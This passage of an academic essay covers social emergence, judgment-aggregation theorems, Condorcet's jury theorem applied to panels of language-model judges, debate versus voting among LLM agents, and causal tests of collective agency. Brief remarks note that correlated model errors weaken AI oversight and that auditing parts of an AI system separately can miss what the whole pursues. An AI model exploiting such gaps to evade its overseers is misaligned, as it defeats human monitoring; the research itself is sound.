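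The members of a coalition must all have exactly the same goal. Two tennis players who each want to win have rival goals, but they share a goal if both want a game of tennis. Bankers are not a coalition if each wants only their own bank to survive. Traders in a market are likewise a combination, because each seeks their own profit, although the company that runs a stock exchange is a collective. People in a queue are not a coalition just because each wants to be served, but they become one if they also want everyone served in order and are ready to send a queue-jumper to the back. Welsh speakers are a combination, but those who campaign to keep the language alive are a coalition.

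Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that three categories can cover all groups and prefers to start from what the members know, which allows for more fluid cases. The queue supports this to some extent, because it can become a coalition as soon as somebody pushes in. But Collins accepts that groups change category. Protest movements often begin as combinations and become collectives, with no exact moment when they change.

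Collins's last category is too broad to show what lies between a sum and an agent. It groups the speakers of Welsh with you, me and Shakespeare, although only the Welsh speakers maintain a pattern that shapes how each of them talks. Collins has no reason to separate the two groups, because neither can bear duties. But to find emergent social entities, we have to ask how a pattern in turn affects the people who produce it.

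### How a pattern acts on its makers

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy calls this structure self-transcendence, a term he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In a market, traders take the price as given, although their choices jointly determine it. *Crisis and the Sacred* (Dupuy, 2013) describes such an order as arising within the group and then seeming to dominate each member from outside.

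Expectations can work the same way. Suppose firms assume nobody will buy their goods, so they don't hire, while workers assume there are no jobs, so they don't spend. Both turn out to be right, and everyone is worse off. No single firm can end the slump by hiring, because its new staff would spend most of their wages elsewhere.

Hayek trusted the blind forces of the market to lead in a good direction. Dupuy does not, and he argues that a market organises itself even in a panic. In *Social Self–Organization and Self–Deconstruction*, Dupuy (2017) goes further, suggesting that the processes that build a social order may be the same ones that destroy it. For example, depositors leave their money in a bank partly because others do, and in a bank run they take it out because others do. Grinbaum borrows the idea of self-transcendence to describe the message-board society of July 2026.

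Dupuy says little about what happens inside the traders. The Italian cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi took up that question in research on simulated societies, where programs stand in for people. In an early model by the economist Thomas Schelling, households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. They can end up in sharply divided districts even when they would accept quite mixed surroundings. Conte, Andrighetto and colleagues (2007), in *Emergent and Immergent Effects in Complex Social Systems*, use this model to explain emergence. The households' rules produce the segregation, although it is not part of any rule.

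In human societies, the pattern can also change what people believe or want. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini call this *immergence* in *Emergence In the Loop*. Interaction among agents produces a regularity, which leads the agents to form a new belief or goal and then change their behaviour to conform. The summary of *Loops in Social Dynamics* adds that this feedback makes the pattern much more likely to recur. Schelling's households would show immergence if they came to think of a district as belonging to people like them, and told newcomers so.

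In Conte and Castelfranchi's approach, people can sustain some social patterns without understanding them. According to Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, a norm works only if people have it in mind, but many other social patterns don't require this. People eat because they are hungry, and until recently nobody knew what proteins were. Likewise, shoppers act as consumers in an economy while thinking only about shoes. Castelfranchi suspects that they would play this role badly if they saw how marketing creates their needs. Something in their minds must sustain the pattern, but it can be a wish or a belief about shoes.

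Similarly, Dupuy's traders watch the price all day but see it as given rather than as something they are making. This is one reason such an order can feel external even to those who keep it going.

### One loop in stages

An apartment building has one washing machine in the basement. Three tenants who find it busy leave their laundry baskets in front of it, because the baskets are heavy and the stairs are steep. At this stage there is only repeated behaviour, which each tenant engages in for their own reasons, without meaning to communicate anything.

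Then Ines moves in. She sees three baskets in a row and concludes that they mark places in a line. The owners didn't intend this, but her mistake makes no difference to what happens next. She expects the others to use the machine in the order of the baskets and to be annoyed if she goes ahead of them. So she complies, putting her basket at the end and waiting, even when the machine stops and nobody else is in the basement. The next tenant to come down sees four baskets, which is better evidence of a rule than Ines had.

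Over the following months, the rule acquires the features Durkheim described. A man who ignores the line finds his wet shirts on the floor. Somebody pins up a note about the baskets, so the rule now exists in writing even when nobody is doing any washing. The original three tenants move out, and the rule remains in the building, although nobody ever decided on it.

If Ines had left her basket there only because it was heavy, her behaviour would look the same but there would be no loop. Andrighetto and colleagues raise this problem for theories of fairness. Agents may all behave fairly because each has separately learned that fairness is in its interest, or because each is yielding to pressure from the others, and we can't tell which from their behaviour alone. We could find out in the basement by making the baskets light. Tenants who were only avoiding the weight would then carry them upstairs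 again, while those keeping a place would still leave them.

### Which criteria are necessary

Four features are plausible marks of an emergent social entity. It survives when new members replace old ones, it gives members different roles, it affects them in ways that their own tasks don't explain, and they recognise it. A traffic jam, a flock of starlings and the unwritten code by which journalists protect their sources have these features to very different degrees.

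| | Traffic jam | Flock of starlings | Journalists' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survives turnover** | Yes, for hours | Yes, for an evening | Yes, for generations |
| **Has different roles** | No | No | Yes: reporter, editor, source |
| **Has effects that members' own tasks don't explain** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Members recognise it** | Yes, and this helps to end it | Probably not | Yes, and this keeps it going |

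If a pattern persists while its members are replaced, that is good evidence that it is a social institution, but such persistence is neither sufficient nor necessary. A traffic jam can continue after all its original cars have left, yet it is hardly a social institution. An institution has to last, but it need not outlast its members. A couple's division of the housework, for example, may bind them both for forty years and end when one of them dies.

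Different roles aren't necessary either. Everyone who shakes hands does the same thing, and so does everyone who uses a shared name. Roles are still worth looking for, because a group with roles has more structure than a shared habit would give it and can do things that no member could do alone.

Effects on members are necessary, because a group without them would be a mere aggregate. A commuter who wants to reach the office by nine sits motionless in a traffic jam, and a journalist who wants an easy life follows the profession's code and goes to court rather than name a source. You wouldn't predict what either does from their own aims alone. But the jam affects its members as easily as the code does, so such effects can't be sufficient.

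The jam and the code differ in what happens when people recognize them. Drivers who hear about a jam on the radio take another road, which shrinks the jam, whereas a trainee journalist who learns about the code becomes one more person who keeps it and teaches it to the next trainee. So recognition counts only if it leads members to reproduce the pattern.

Even then, requiring explicit recognition in every case is too strict. A child learns to form plurals without being able to state the rule, and will pass it on to her own children. It seems right to require only that taking part in the pattern changes the members in a way that leads them to continue it. Learning plurals meets this requirement because it gives the child new dispositions. The flock does not meet it, at least on the usual model, in which each bird only adjusts to its nearest neighbours, so a starling leaves with the same dispositions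 it arrived with.

Participants do have to recognise a pattern when it includes rules and commitments. A tenant can't tell a neighbour that he has jumped the line unless she has some idea of the line. Whether a group has authority over its members depends on patterns of this kind, because an agent can only treat something as a reason if it has registered it.

The weaker requirement is awkward to apply to AI agents. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so by that measure it leaves a group as it came, like the starling. But the text it has read also affects what it does. An agent that finds a rule in a shared file can apply it to later tasks where nobody is demonstrating it, for as long as the rule stays in its context or notes. The loop is complete if the agent then copies the rule into a file that others will read.

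The upper boundary, where a social entity becomes an agent, is no sharper. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has no satisfactory answer to what distinguishes a real "superagent" from agents who merely spend time together, and instead asks whether the intentional stance is useful for the group as a whole. It is not much use for a market, because a market's movements serve no single set of goals. Kulveit is also looking for a mathematical theory in which the whole and its parts are objects of the same type. Such a theory would suit a corporation and its departments, but it would not cover the line of baskets, which is a different type of thing from the tenants.

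### Is there anything there besides individuals?

A sceptic will say that the basement contains only tenants and their beliefs about one another, and that "the rule about baskets" is just shorthand for them. Durkheim would have rejected this. *Durkheim on How to Explain Society*, a teaching introduction to another chapter of his book, describes his opposition to explaining social forms by individual psychology or intention. He also wrote that a crowd's hearts beat together because a single force drives them. Such a force is hard to accept in the case of the baskets, where every step of the loop depends on somebody's thinking.

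The sceptic's list is still too short. The philosopher Brian Epstein argues that the grounds of a social fact, meaning what makes it the case rather than what caused it, often include more than people and their attitudes. If Ines's basket is at the front, it is her turn, even if she has forgotten about it and everyone else is out. The tenants' attitudes play a different role, which Epstein calls anchoring. They established the rule that a basket's position determines whose turn it is. Durkheim similarly counted roads and styles of housing among social facts.

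The sceptic can accept all this and add baskets to the list, and the group would still not be an extra ingredient. But an emergent social entity doesn't need to be one, as Grinbaum also says of the message-board society. As with group agents, we may need the pattern to explain what a member does even if the pattern is nothing over and above its parts.

Definitions of emergence often treat these two questions as one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives a working definition for systems of AI agents, in which the behaviour of the whole is emergent if it arises through interaction and nobody can deduce or explain it from the behaviour of the single components. The word "single" matters because anyone can derive Schelling's divided districts by running the model with all the households in it, even though nobody could discover them by studying one household.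 If the definition also ruled out that kind of derivation, it would exclude Schelling's districts, the standard example of emergence.

Castelfranchi argues that an explanation of a social pattern has to go through individual minds, because only they direct people's actions, but that listing what is in those minds is not enough. Members don't understand, negotiate or plan most of what they bring about together. Schelling's households might all sincerely say that they like a mixed neighbourhood, but you couldn't predict the result from their opinions, because it also depends on who lives next to whom and who moves first.

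Trying to change the pattern also shows what it explains. Suppose the landlord is tired of tripping over baskets and persuades Ines that the line is silly. She uses the machine when it is free and finds her laundry on the floor, as the man before her did, so the next day she puts her basket back in the line. Persuading each of the other tenants separately would have the same result, as long as each thinks the rest still keep to the rule. A notice that they all see, or a second machine, will work better.

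## What theorems on voting show about groups and their members

Three AI reviewers, A, B and C, have to decide whether a software release is safe. They agree that it is safe if and only if the tests pass and there are no known flaws, and each of them applies this rule correctly. Their votes look like this:

| | Do the tests pass? | Are there no known flaws? | Is the release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
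| **A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **B** | Yes | No | No |
| **C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three reviewers agree that a release is safe if its tests pass and it has no known flaws. A majority of two to one may find that the tests pass, another that there are no known flaws, and a third that the release is not safe. These majority views contradict one another, although no reviewer has made a mistake in logic. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, yet most find the defendant not liable.

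A majority of a group can accept every premise of an argument even when all its members reject the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers who own their company and consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the guard only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points and accepts the other two. So a majority accepts every point, but all three vote against the guard.

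### The impossibility theorem

Combining members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of group judgments is called judgment aggregation. List and Pettit wanted to know whether some other rule could do better than majority voting. They required the group's judgments to be complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). They also set three conditions for the rule:

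- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity.** If members swap their sets of judgments with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question. If exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

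List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements once a group of two or more members has to judge two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

The example of the three reviewers shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two reviewers accept that the tests pass, two accept that there are no known flaws, and two accept that these claims are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the proposition that the two claims are not both true, so completeness forces it to accept that they are. It must then also accept that the tests pass, which it has already rejected.

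The same argument works for any larger odd number of reviewers if we add them in pairs, with one answering yes to everything and the other no. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the numbers stay equal. In an even-sized group, an even split over whether the release is safe is enough, because the group would then have to accept both views or neither.

This proof doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, so a rule that requires two thirds of the votes fails too. Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit themselves call it somewhat controversial. The release is safe because of the answers to the other two questions, which seems a good reason to settle the question of its safety differently.

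### Ways out

The reviewers could vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, in which case they would declare the release safe. This gives up systematicity, and it works as long as the members agree on which questions are the premises, but they may disagree. Reviewer B might be surer that the release is unsafe than about any single flaw, and reason backwards from that conclusion. In the workers' case, voting on the premises would also commit the company to a sacrifice that every owner rejects.

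Voting on the conclusion alone avoids that but leaves the group with no agreed grounds for its decision. The two methods also have different error rates. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of everything else. If the release is safe, voting on the premises clears it about 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion about 70%. If the tests pass but there is a known flaw, voting on the premises wrongly clears the release about 9% of the time and voting on the conclusion about 7%. A team that fears a bad release more than a delay therefore has some reason to vote on the conclusion.

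A group can also take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones. If the reviewers start with the tests and the flaws, they conclude that the release is safe. If they start with safety and then take the tests, they conclude that the release is unsafe and the tests pass, which implies that there is a known flaw, although only B knows of one. Moen's point about agenda-setters therefore also applies to the order of the questions.

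Giving some members more weight breaks anonymity, but a little extra weight doesn't help. If A's vote counts double, the vote on safety becomes a tie, and if it counts triple, A decides everything. If no reviewer can match the other two combined, any two can still outvote the third, so the original problem remains. List and Pettit consider the extreme case, in which one member's judgments become the group's. They also suggest a milder version in which an appointed person steps in only when the votes conflict, subject to appeal.

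Sometimes the members' views are similar enough for majority voting to work. If C had found a flaw as well as failed tests, the reviewers would form a line from A, the most favourable, through B to C. On every question, those who say yes would stand at one end of the line. List proved that with an odd number of members arranged like this, the majority always agrees with the member in the middle. The group would adopt B's views, which are consistent. Discussion might produce such an arrangement, but there is no guarantee that it will.

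Finally, a group can leave some questions open. With $k$ questions, it avoids contradicting itself if it accepts only what more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support. The release involves three questions, so the group needs more than two thirds. Three reviewers would therefore have to be unanimous, and on the votes above they would have no view on any of the questions. This is tolerable if the release can wait. List and Pettit think most groups that worked this way would get nothing done.

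### Overriding a majority

To answer all three questions coherently, the reviewers must reject at least one view that most of them hold. List and Pettit infer that groups in general can be reliably rational only by being less responsive to their members. They later interpret the resulting gap between a group's views and its members' views as a sign of a group mind.

But a voting rule can be coherent without being an agent. A short program can count the reviewers' votes on two premises and print "safe" when both pass. Its output will always be consistent and will sometimes contradict most of the reviewers, but the program doesn't use the conclusion for anything. A committee whose members can always be ordered from most to least favourable can hold coherent views and act on them for years without ever overriding a majority. If that committee is an agent, something other than overriding majorities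 must make it one.

A better argument for agency comes from decisions made over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions are relevant. A single count of votes wouldn't reflect them, but the party could take them into account with something like Pettit's straw vote. The theorem shows that such a party can't rely on a new poll of its members for every question. It needs some further arrangement, and whether the party is an agent depends on what that arrangement does and whether the party acts on the results.

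### Condorcet's jury theorem

Coherence is also no guarantee of truth. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Suppose each of $n$ members is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $n$ is odd. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

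which adds up the chances of every result in which more than half are right. If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. With members who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Among 101 such members, we should expect about 61 right votes, give or take five, so it takes unusually bad luck to end up with fewer than 51. If members are right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

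Even a very reliable group will often look divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will almost never produce a wrong majority. Yet about 61% of the time, at least two of them will vote against the majority.

The assumption of independence does most of the work. Suppose that half the time all 101 members share a single judgment, which is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right only

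$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.79$$

of the time, and a group of any size would stay below 80%.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) argues that independence and competence are also hard to have together. Suppose reviewers rely on a shared test log that is sometimes misleading. Across many releases, each reviewer may be right most of the time, but their errors coincide whenever the log misleads them all. If we consider only releases with a misleading log, the reviewers' remaining errors may well be independent, but each reviewer is probably wrong, so adding reviewers makes a correct majority less likely.

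### How often models make the same errors

Two language models can make the same mistake without exchanging a message, for instance because they learned from the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and designs.

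Comparing shared errors with random choice is a weak test of independence, because some wrong answers are tempting and would attract independent people too. For a vote, though, it hardly matters why the errors coincide. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. This similarity affects how models mark each other's work. One Qwen model, acting as judge, scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

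*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows that shared errors can make a panel of models less accurate than independent judges would be. Nine models from seven families judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. On 1,000 such items, the panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results for fifteen models. Those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

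| Panel and task | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, whether a sentence follows (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Nine models, whether a sentence follows (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Nine models, choosing between two hypotheses | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because nobody knew which model was best until the answers had been marked. On the first task, the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so picking one at random would, on average, have done worse than using the panel. A panel can also outperform every one of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts did so even though their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

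Recent models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. A majority of the three would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of only about 0.2 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. But they were individually so much less accurate that their majority was right only 60% of the time, with ties counted as errors.

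The effective number of votes is therefore a poor guide to a panel's accuracy, as Hossain and colleagues warn. In the example of the 101 members who share a judgment half the time, the correlation is 0.5 and the effective number of votes is just under two. Yet the group is right 79% of the time, while two independent members who break ties by coin toss would be right 60% of the time.

Correlations between pairs of members don't fully determine how errors are distributed across the group. For example, three reviewers might each be wrong half the time. In one case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and on each remaining quarter a different reviewer is the only one wrong. In another, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and on each remaining quarter a different reviewer is the only one right. The errors of any two reviewers are uncorrelated in both cases, but the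 majority is right on 75% of the questions in the first case and 25% in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate one would predict from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among these models could have scored above 94.8%, because a vote can't return an answer that no model gave. The 5.2% figure is rough, because 17 is a small number and an error in the answer key would look like an error shared by all the models.

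Correlated errors do not make models a group in any interesting sense. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities. On one data set, the correlation between the errors of two answers across questions was 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. On any given question, one model's answers varied independently around the same wrong value, so their agreement required no contact between them.

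### Debate or a plain vote

Agents that talk to each other may spot each other's mistakes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether this helps. Five copies of a small language model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In the plain vote, the most common answer won. In the debates, the agents exchanged answers and could revise their own for two, three or five rounds. In some debates every agent saw all the answers, in others each agent saw only some of them, and in others a central agent pooled them.

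| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | One agent | Plain vote | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Longer debates generally did worse. When five Qwen agents all saw each other's answers, their average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Debate beat voting on some benchmarks, such as a medical one where agents with roles like doctor and psychologist reached 84% after two rounds, compared with 82% for a vote. A larger model with 32 billion parameters did about equally well with debate and voting on the two benchmarks Choi and colleagues tried.

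They explain the result with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent has a store of weights for the possible answers, like an urn of coloured balls. It answers by drawing at random in proportion to the weights, and when it sees another agent's answer, it adds a ball of that colour. Let $p_t$ be the share of an agent's weight on the correct answer after round $t$. If the agents it listens to are on average as well informed as it is, then

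$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{state after round } t-1] = p_{t-1}.$$

A process like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is a martingale. A single debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average they end up no closer to it. Their answers may also become more alike, which would leave less independent information for the final vote to combine.

This model makes the questionable assumption that agents respond only to how many others gave an answer, so a good argument can't move them. A wrong proof may look convincing until somebody points to the bad step, and that correction should then matter more than how many agents make it. Choi and colleagues showed how much an advantage for correct answers could matter by making every agent keep a correct answer once it had given one. After five rounds, accuracy in formal logic rose from 50% to 68%. Real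 agents can't follow that rule, because they don't know which answers are correct. When agents leaned towards the previous round's majority instead, debate became more accurate but on average was still slightly less accurate than the plain vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theory with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial majority under other conditions.

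Later work mostly supports voting over discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which debate among copies of one model often failed to beat voting that used the same amount of computing. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), models discussed moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts in view, and the group got 19.2% of them wrong. Because the single model had judged every case correctly, the test could only reveal harm from discussion, but it does show that a group can lose facts in discussion that one member would have used. A group whose members influence each other may therefore be more than the sum of its members and still judge less well than one of them would alone.

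### What a tally is evidence of

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Whether the tests pass is a question with a correct answer. If the reviewers vote on a name for the release, a large majority shows which name most of them prefer, but it doesn't make the other name incorrect.

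Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a related distinction in *The Social Contract* (1762) between the will of all and the general will. The will of all is the sum of what people want for themselves, whereas the general will aims at their common interest. For example, in a village with one well during a drought, each household would like to draw more than its share. Following the will of all would empty the well. The general will would be to limit how much each household draws so that the water lasts, which is in their common interest as villagers.

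Rousseau thought that voters should be asked whether a proposal fits the general will, not whether they like it. Someone who loses the vote then learns that she was mistaken about the general will. This makes sense if a vote is evidence rather than a sum of wishes. In 1988 the political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld used Condorcet's jury theorem to interpret Rousseau this way. On their reading, the common interest is a fact that voters try to discover, and a large majority is likely to find it if each citizen is right more often than not.

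Rousseau also wanted citizens to judge independently, forming their views without communicating. He warned that if they split into factions, there would be only as many votes as factions. The nine judges who were worth about two votes are a similar modern case, though they made the same mistakes without forming a faction.

The Condorcet reading explains why the losing side might defer, but it leaves out much of what makes the general will a *will*. Suppose 80 of 100 villagers judge, correctly, that a limit of ten buckets a day would make the water last. Their vote is good evidence about the well, and a passing engineer could use it like a measurement of the water level, without joining the village or caring whether it has water. But the village has not decided to do anything until the villagers treat the limit as settled and keep to it, which they could have done without a vote. There may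 also be no common interest to discover, for example if half the village lives by its cattle and half by its crops, and the well can't support both.

The same applies when a hundred copies of a language model vote 97 to 3 to keep a shared notebook. If they were asked whether the notebook saves time, the vote is evidence that it does, though much weaker evidence than 97 independent opinions would be. If they were asked what each would prefer, the vote adds up their preferences, which may all come from the same training. Whether the hundred want the notebook as a group depends on what they do after the vote, such as whether they maintain it even when a task would go faster without it.

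## Formal tests of whether a system acts as one

A vote count records what a group did on one occasion. To find out whether the group is pursuing a goal, we also need to know what it would do if circumstances changed. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical test for collective agents. An earlier test, in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), checks whether a group's behaviour contains information that no member carries alone. A positive result would show only that the group is more than an aggregate, not that it wants anything.

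### Agents as mechanisms that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit, since it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

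Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets it 70% of the time and going left only 30%. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will go left.

A causal model of the mouse needs two kinds of variables. Object variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way the mouse goes and where it ends up. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind these events, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses. If somebody moves the mouse to the left after it has chosen, they change an object variable, and the mouse can no longer choose differently. If they permanently change how slippery the ice is, they change a mechanism variable, and the mouse may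 adopt a new rule for choosing.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent in these terms. Let $\tilde S$ be the mechanism behind a decision, let $\tilde c$ be a setting of all the other mechanisms, and let the utility function $U$ give a number to each possible outcome $V$. The mechanism is an agent with utility $U$ if, for every $\tilde c$, it adopts a policy $\tilde s$ such that

$$\tilde s \in \arg\max_{\tilde s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s',\,\tilde c}\,[\,U(V)\,].$$

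A system meets the standard of rationality known as best response if no other policy would give it a higher expected utility, whatever the circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use this standard, but they allow others.

On its own, the definition makes everything an agent. If $U$ gives every outcome the same number, all policies are equally good, so even the rock in the pipe maximises $U$. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are two settings of the other mechanisms under which it would respond differently to the same inputs. The rock fails this test because it behaves the same way in every pipe.

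This condition still admits some odd cases, such as a wooden door that sticks in a damp climate and swings freely in a dry one. The door's response to a push depends on the circumstances, and like everything else it maximises a constant utility, so it counts as a non-trivial agent with that utility. To exclude it, we must also require a utility function that rules out some of the things the door might have done.

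The answer can also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, but the thermostat alone is not, because the designers would have built it differently for that heater. They apply the same reasoning to a program trained by reward. Its policy is frozen once training ends, so the agent is usually the program together with its training process.

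### When several agents count as one

To test a group, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two causal models of it. The low-level model includes every member's decision, and the high-level model replaces some or all of them with a single decision. A function $\tau$ translates low-level outcomes into high-level ones, and a function $\omega$ does the same for changes to the mechanisms. The high-level model is faithful if

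$$P_{\text{low}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,y\big) = P_{\text{high}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)\big)$$

for every change $y$ that $\omega$ can translate. That is, we get the same prediction whether we change something in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or translate the change and work it out in the simple model. The group is a collective agent if its single decision in a faithful high-level model meets the definition of an agent.

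For example, suppose one partner in a café sets the prices and the other orders the stock. We can treat the café as one agent if, however the rent, the cost of coffee or the number of passers-by changes, the partners end up with the same prices and stock that a single owner would choose to maximise profit. This test is a precise version of the intentional stance. Like that stance, it depends only on behaviour, so the café could pass even if the partners didn't speak to each other.

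A group can share a goal and still fail the test. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't contact each other. Meeting at the café is worth 2 to each, meeting at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If each expects the other at the station, each does best by going there, because going to the café would mean missing the other. A single agent controlling both friends would always send them to the café. The low-level model of two separate friends therefore has two stable outcomes, while the high-level model of a single agent has one, so the friends are not a collective agent.

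The two agents become one if each chooses as though the other will adapt to the choice, since both then go to the café. Two copies of a language model with identical instructions could also pass or fail the test, depending on how each reasons about the other. This supports Rovane's view that a shared goal doesn't by itself make two agents one.

### The actor and the critic

Actor–critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, which leads to a state of the world and then to a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, and the critic's utility rises as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward. Neither is maximising reward, because the actor would score just as well with a critic that overrated everything, and the critic would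 score just as well by accurately predicting failures.

Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action A leads to the good state 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. The good state brings a reward 90% of the time and the bad state 10%. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B, so the actor takes B. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to A. In both cases the actor and critic together do what a single reward-maximiser would do.

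Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their one-step version of the design. Their high-level model leaves out the critic and has one decision, which is always the action with the higher expected reward. It predicts correctly under any change in how actions lead to states or states lead to rewards. The system as a whole is therefore an agent whose utility is the reward, even though neither part has that utility.

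This resolves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had left open. A standard test of incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has any incentive to manipulate the state of the world. Yet the system as a whole acts to bring about whichever state is rewarded. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the simpler model as an alternative but hadn't shown why it was legitimate. An auditor who checked each part of a larger AI system separately could likewise miss what the whole was working towards.

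The proof covers only changes that the high-level model can represent. If somebody tampers with the critic so that it favours the worse action, the actor will take that action, and a model without a critic has no variable for the tampering. So the system maximises reward as long as nobody interferes with the critic.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be collective agents. Call a member's mechanism independent if it stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are. Suppose that every member behind a high-level decision has an independent mechanism, that every change in the high-level model corresponds to some change in the low-level one, and that the translation between the models loses no information about the decision's inputs. Then the high-level decision is at most a trivial agent. Roughly, if no member ever changes how it responds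 to its inputs, the group doesn't either.

The translation has to preserve information because otherwise a system can seem to adapt when its rule hasn't changed. For example, a shop might always open in rain and always close in snow. If our high-level model records only "bad weather", the shop will seem to have adapted to its town, because it will open on most bad days in a rainy town and close on most bad days in a snowy one.

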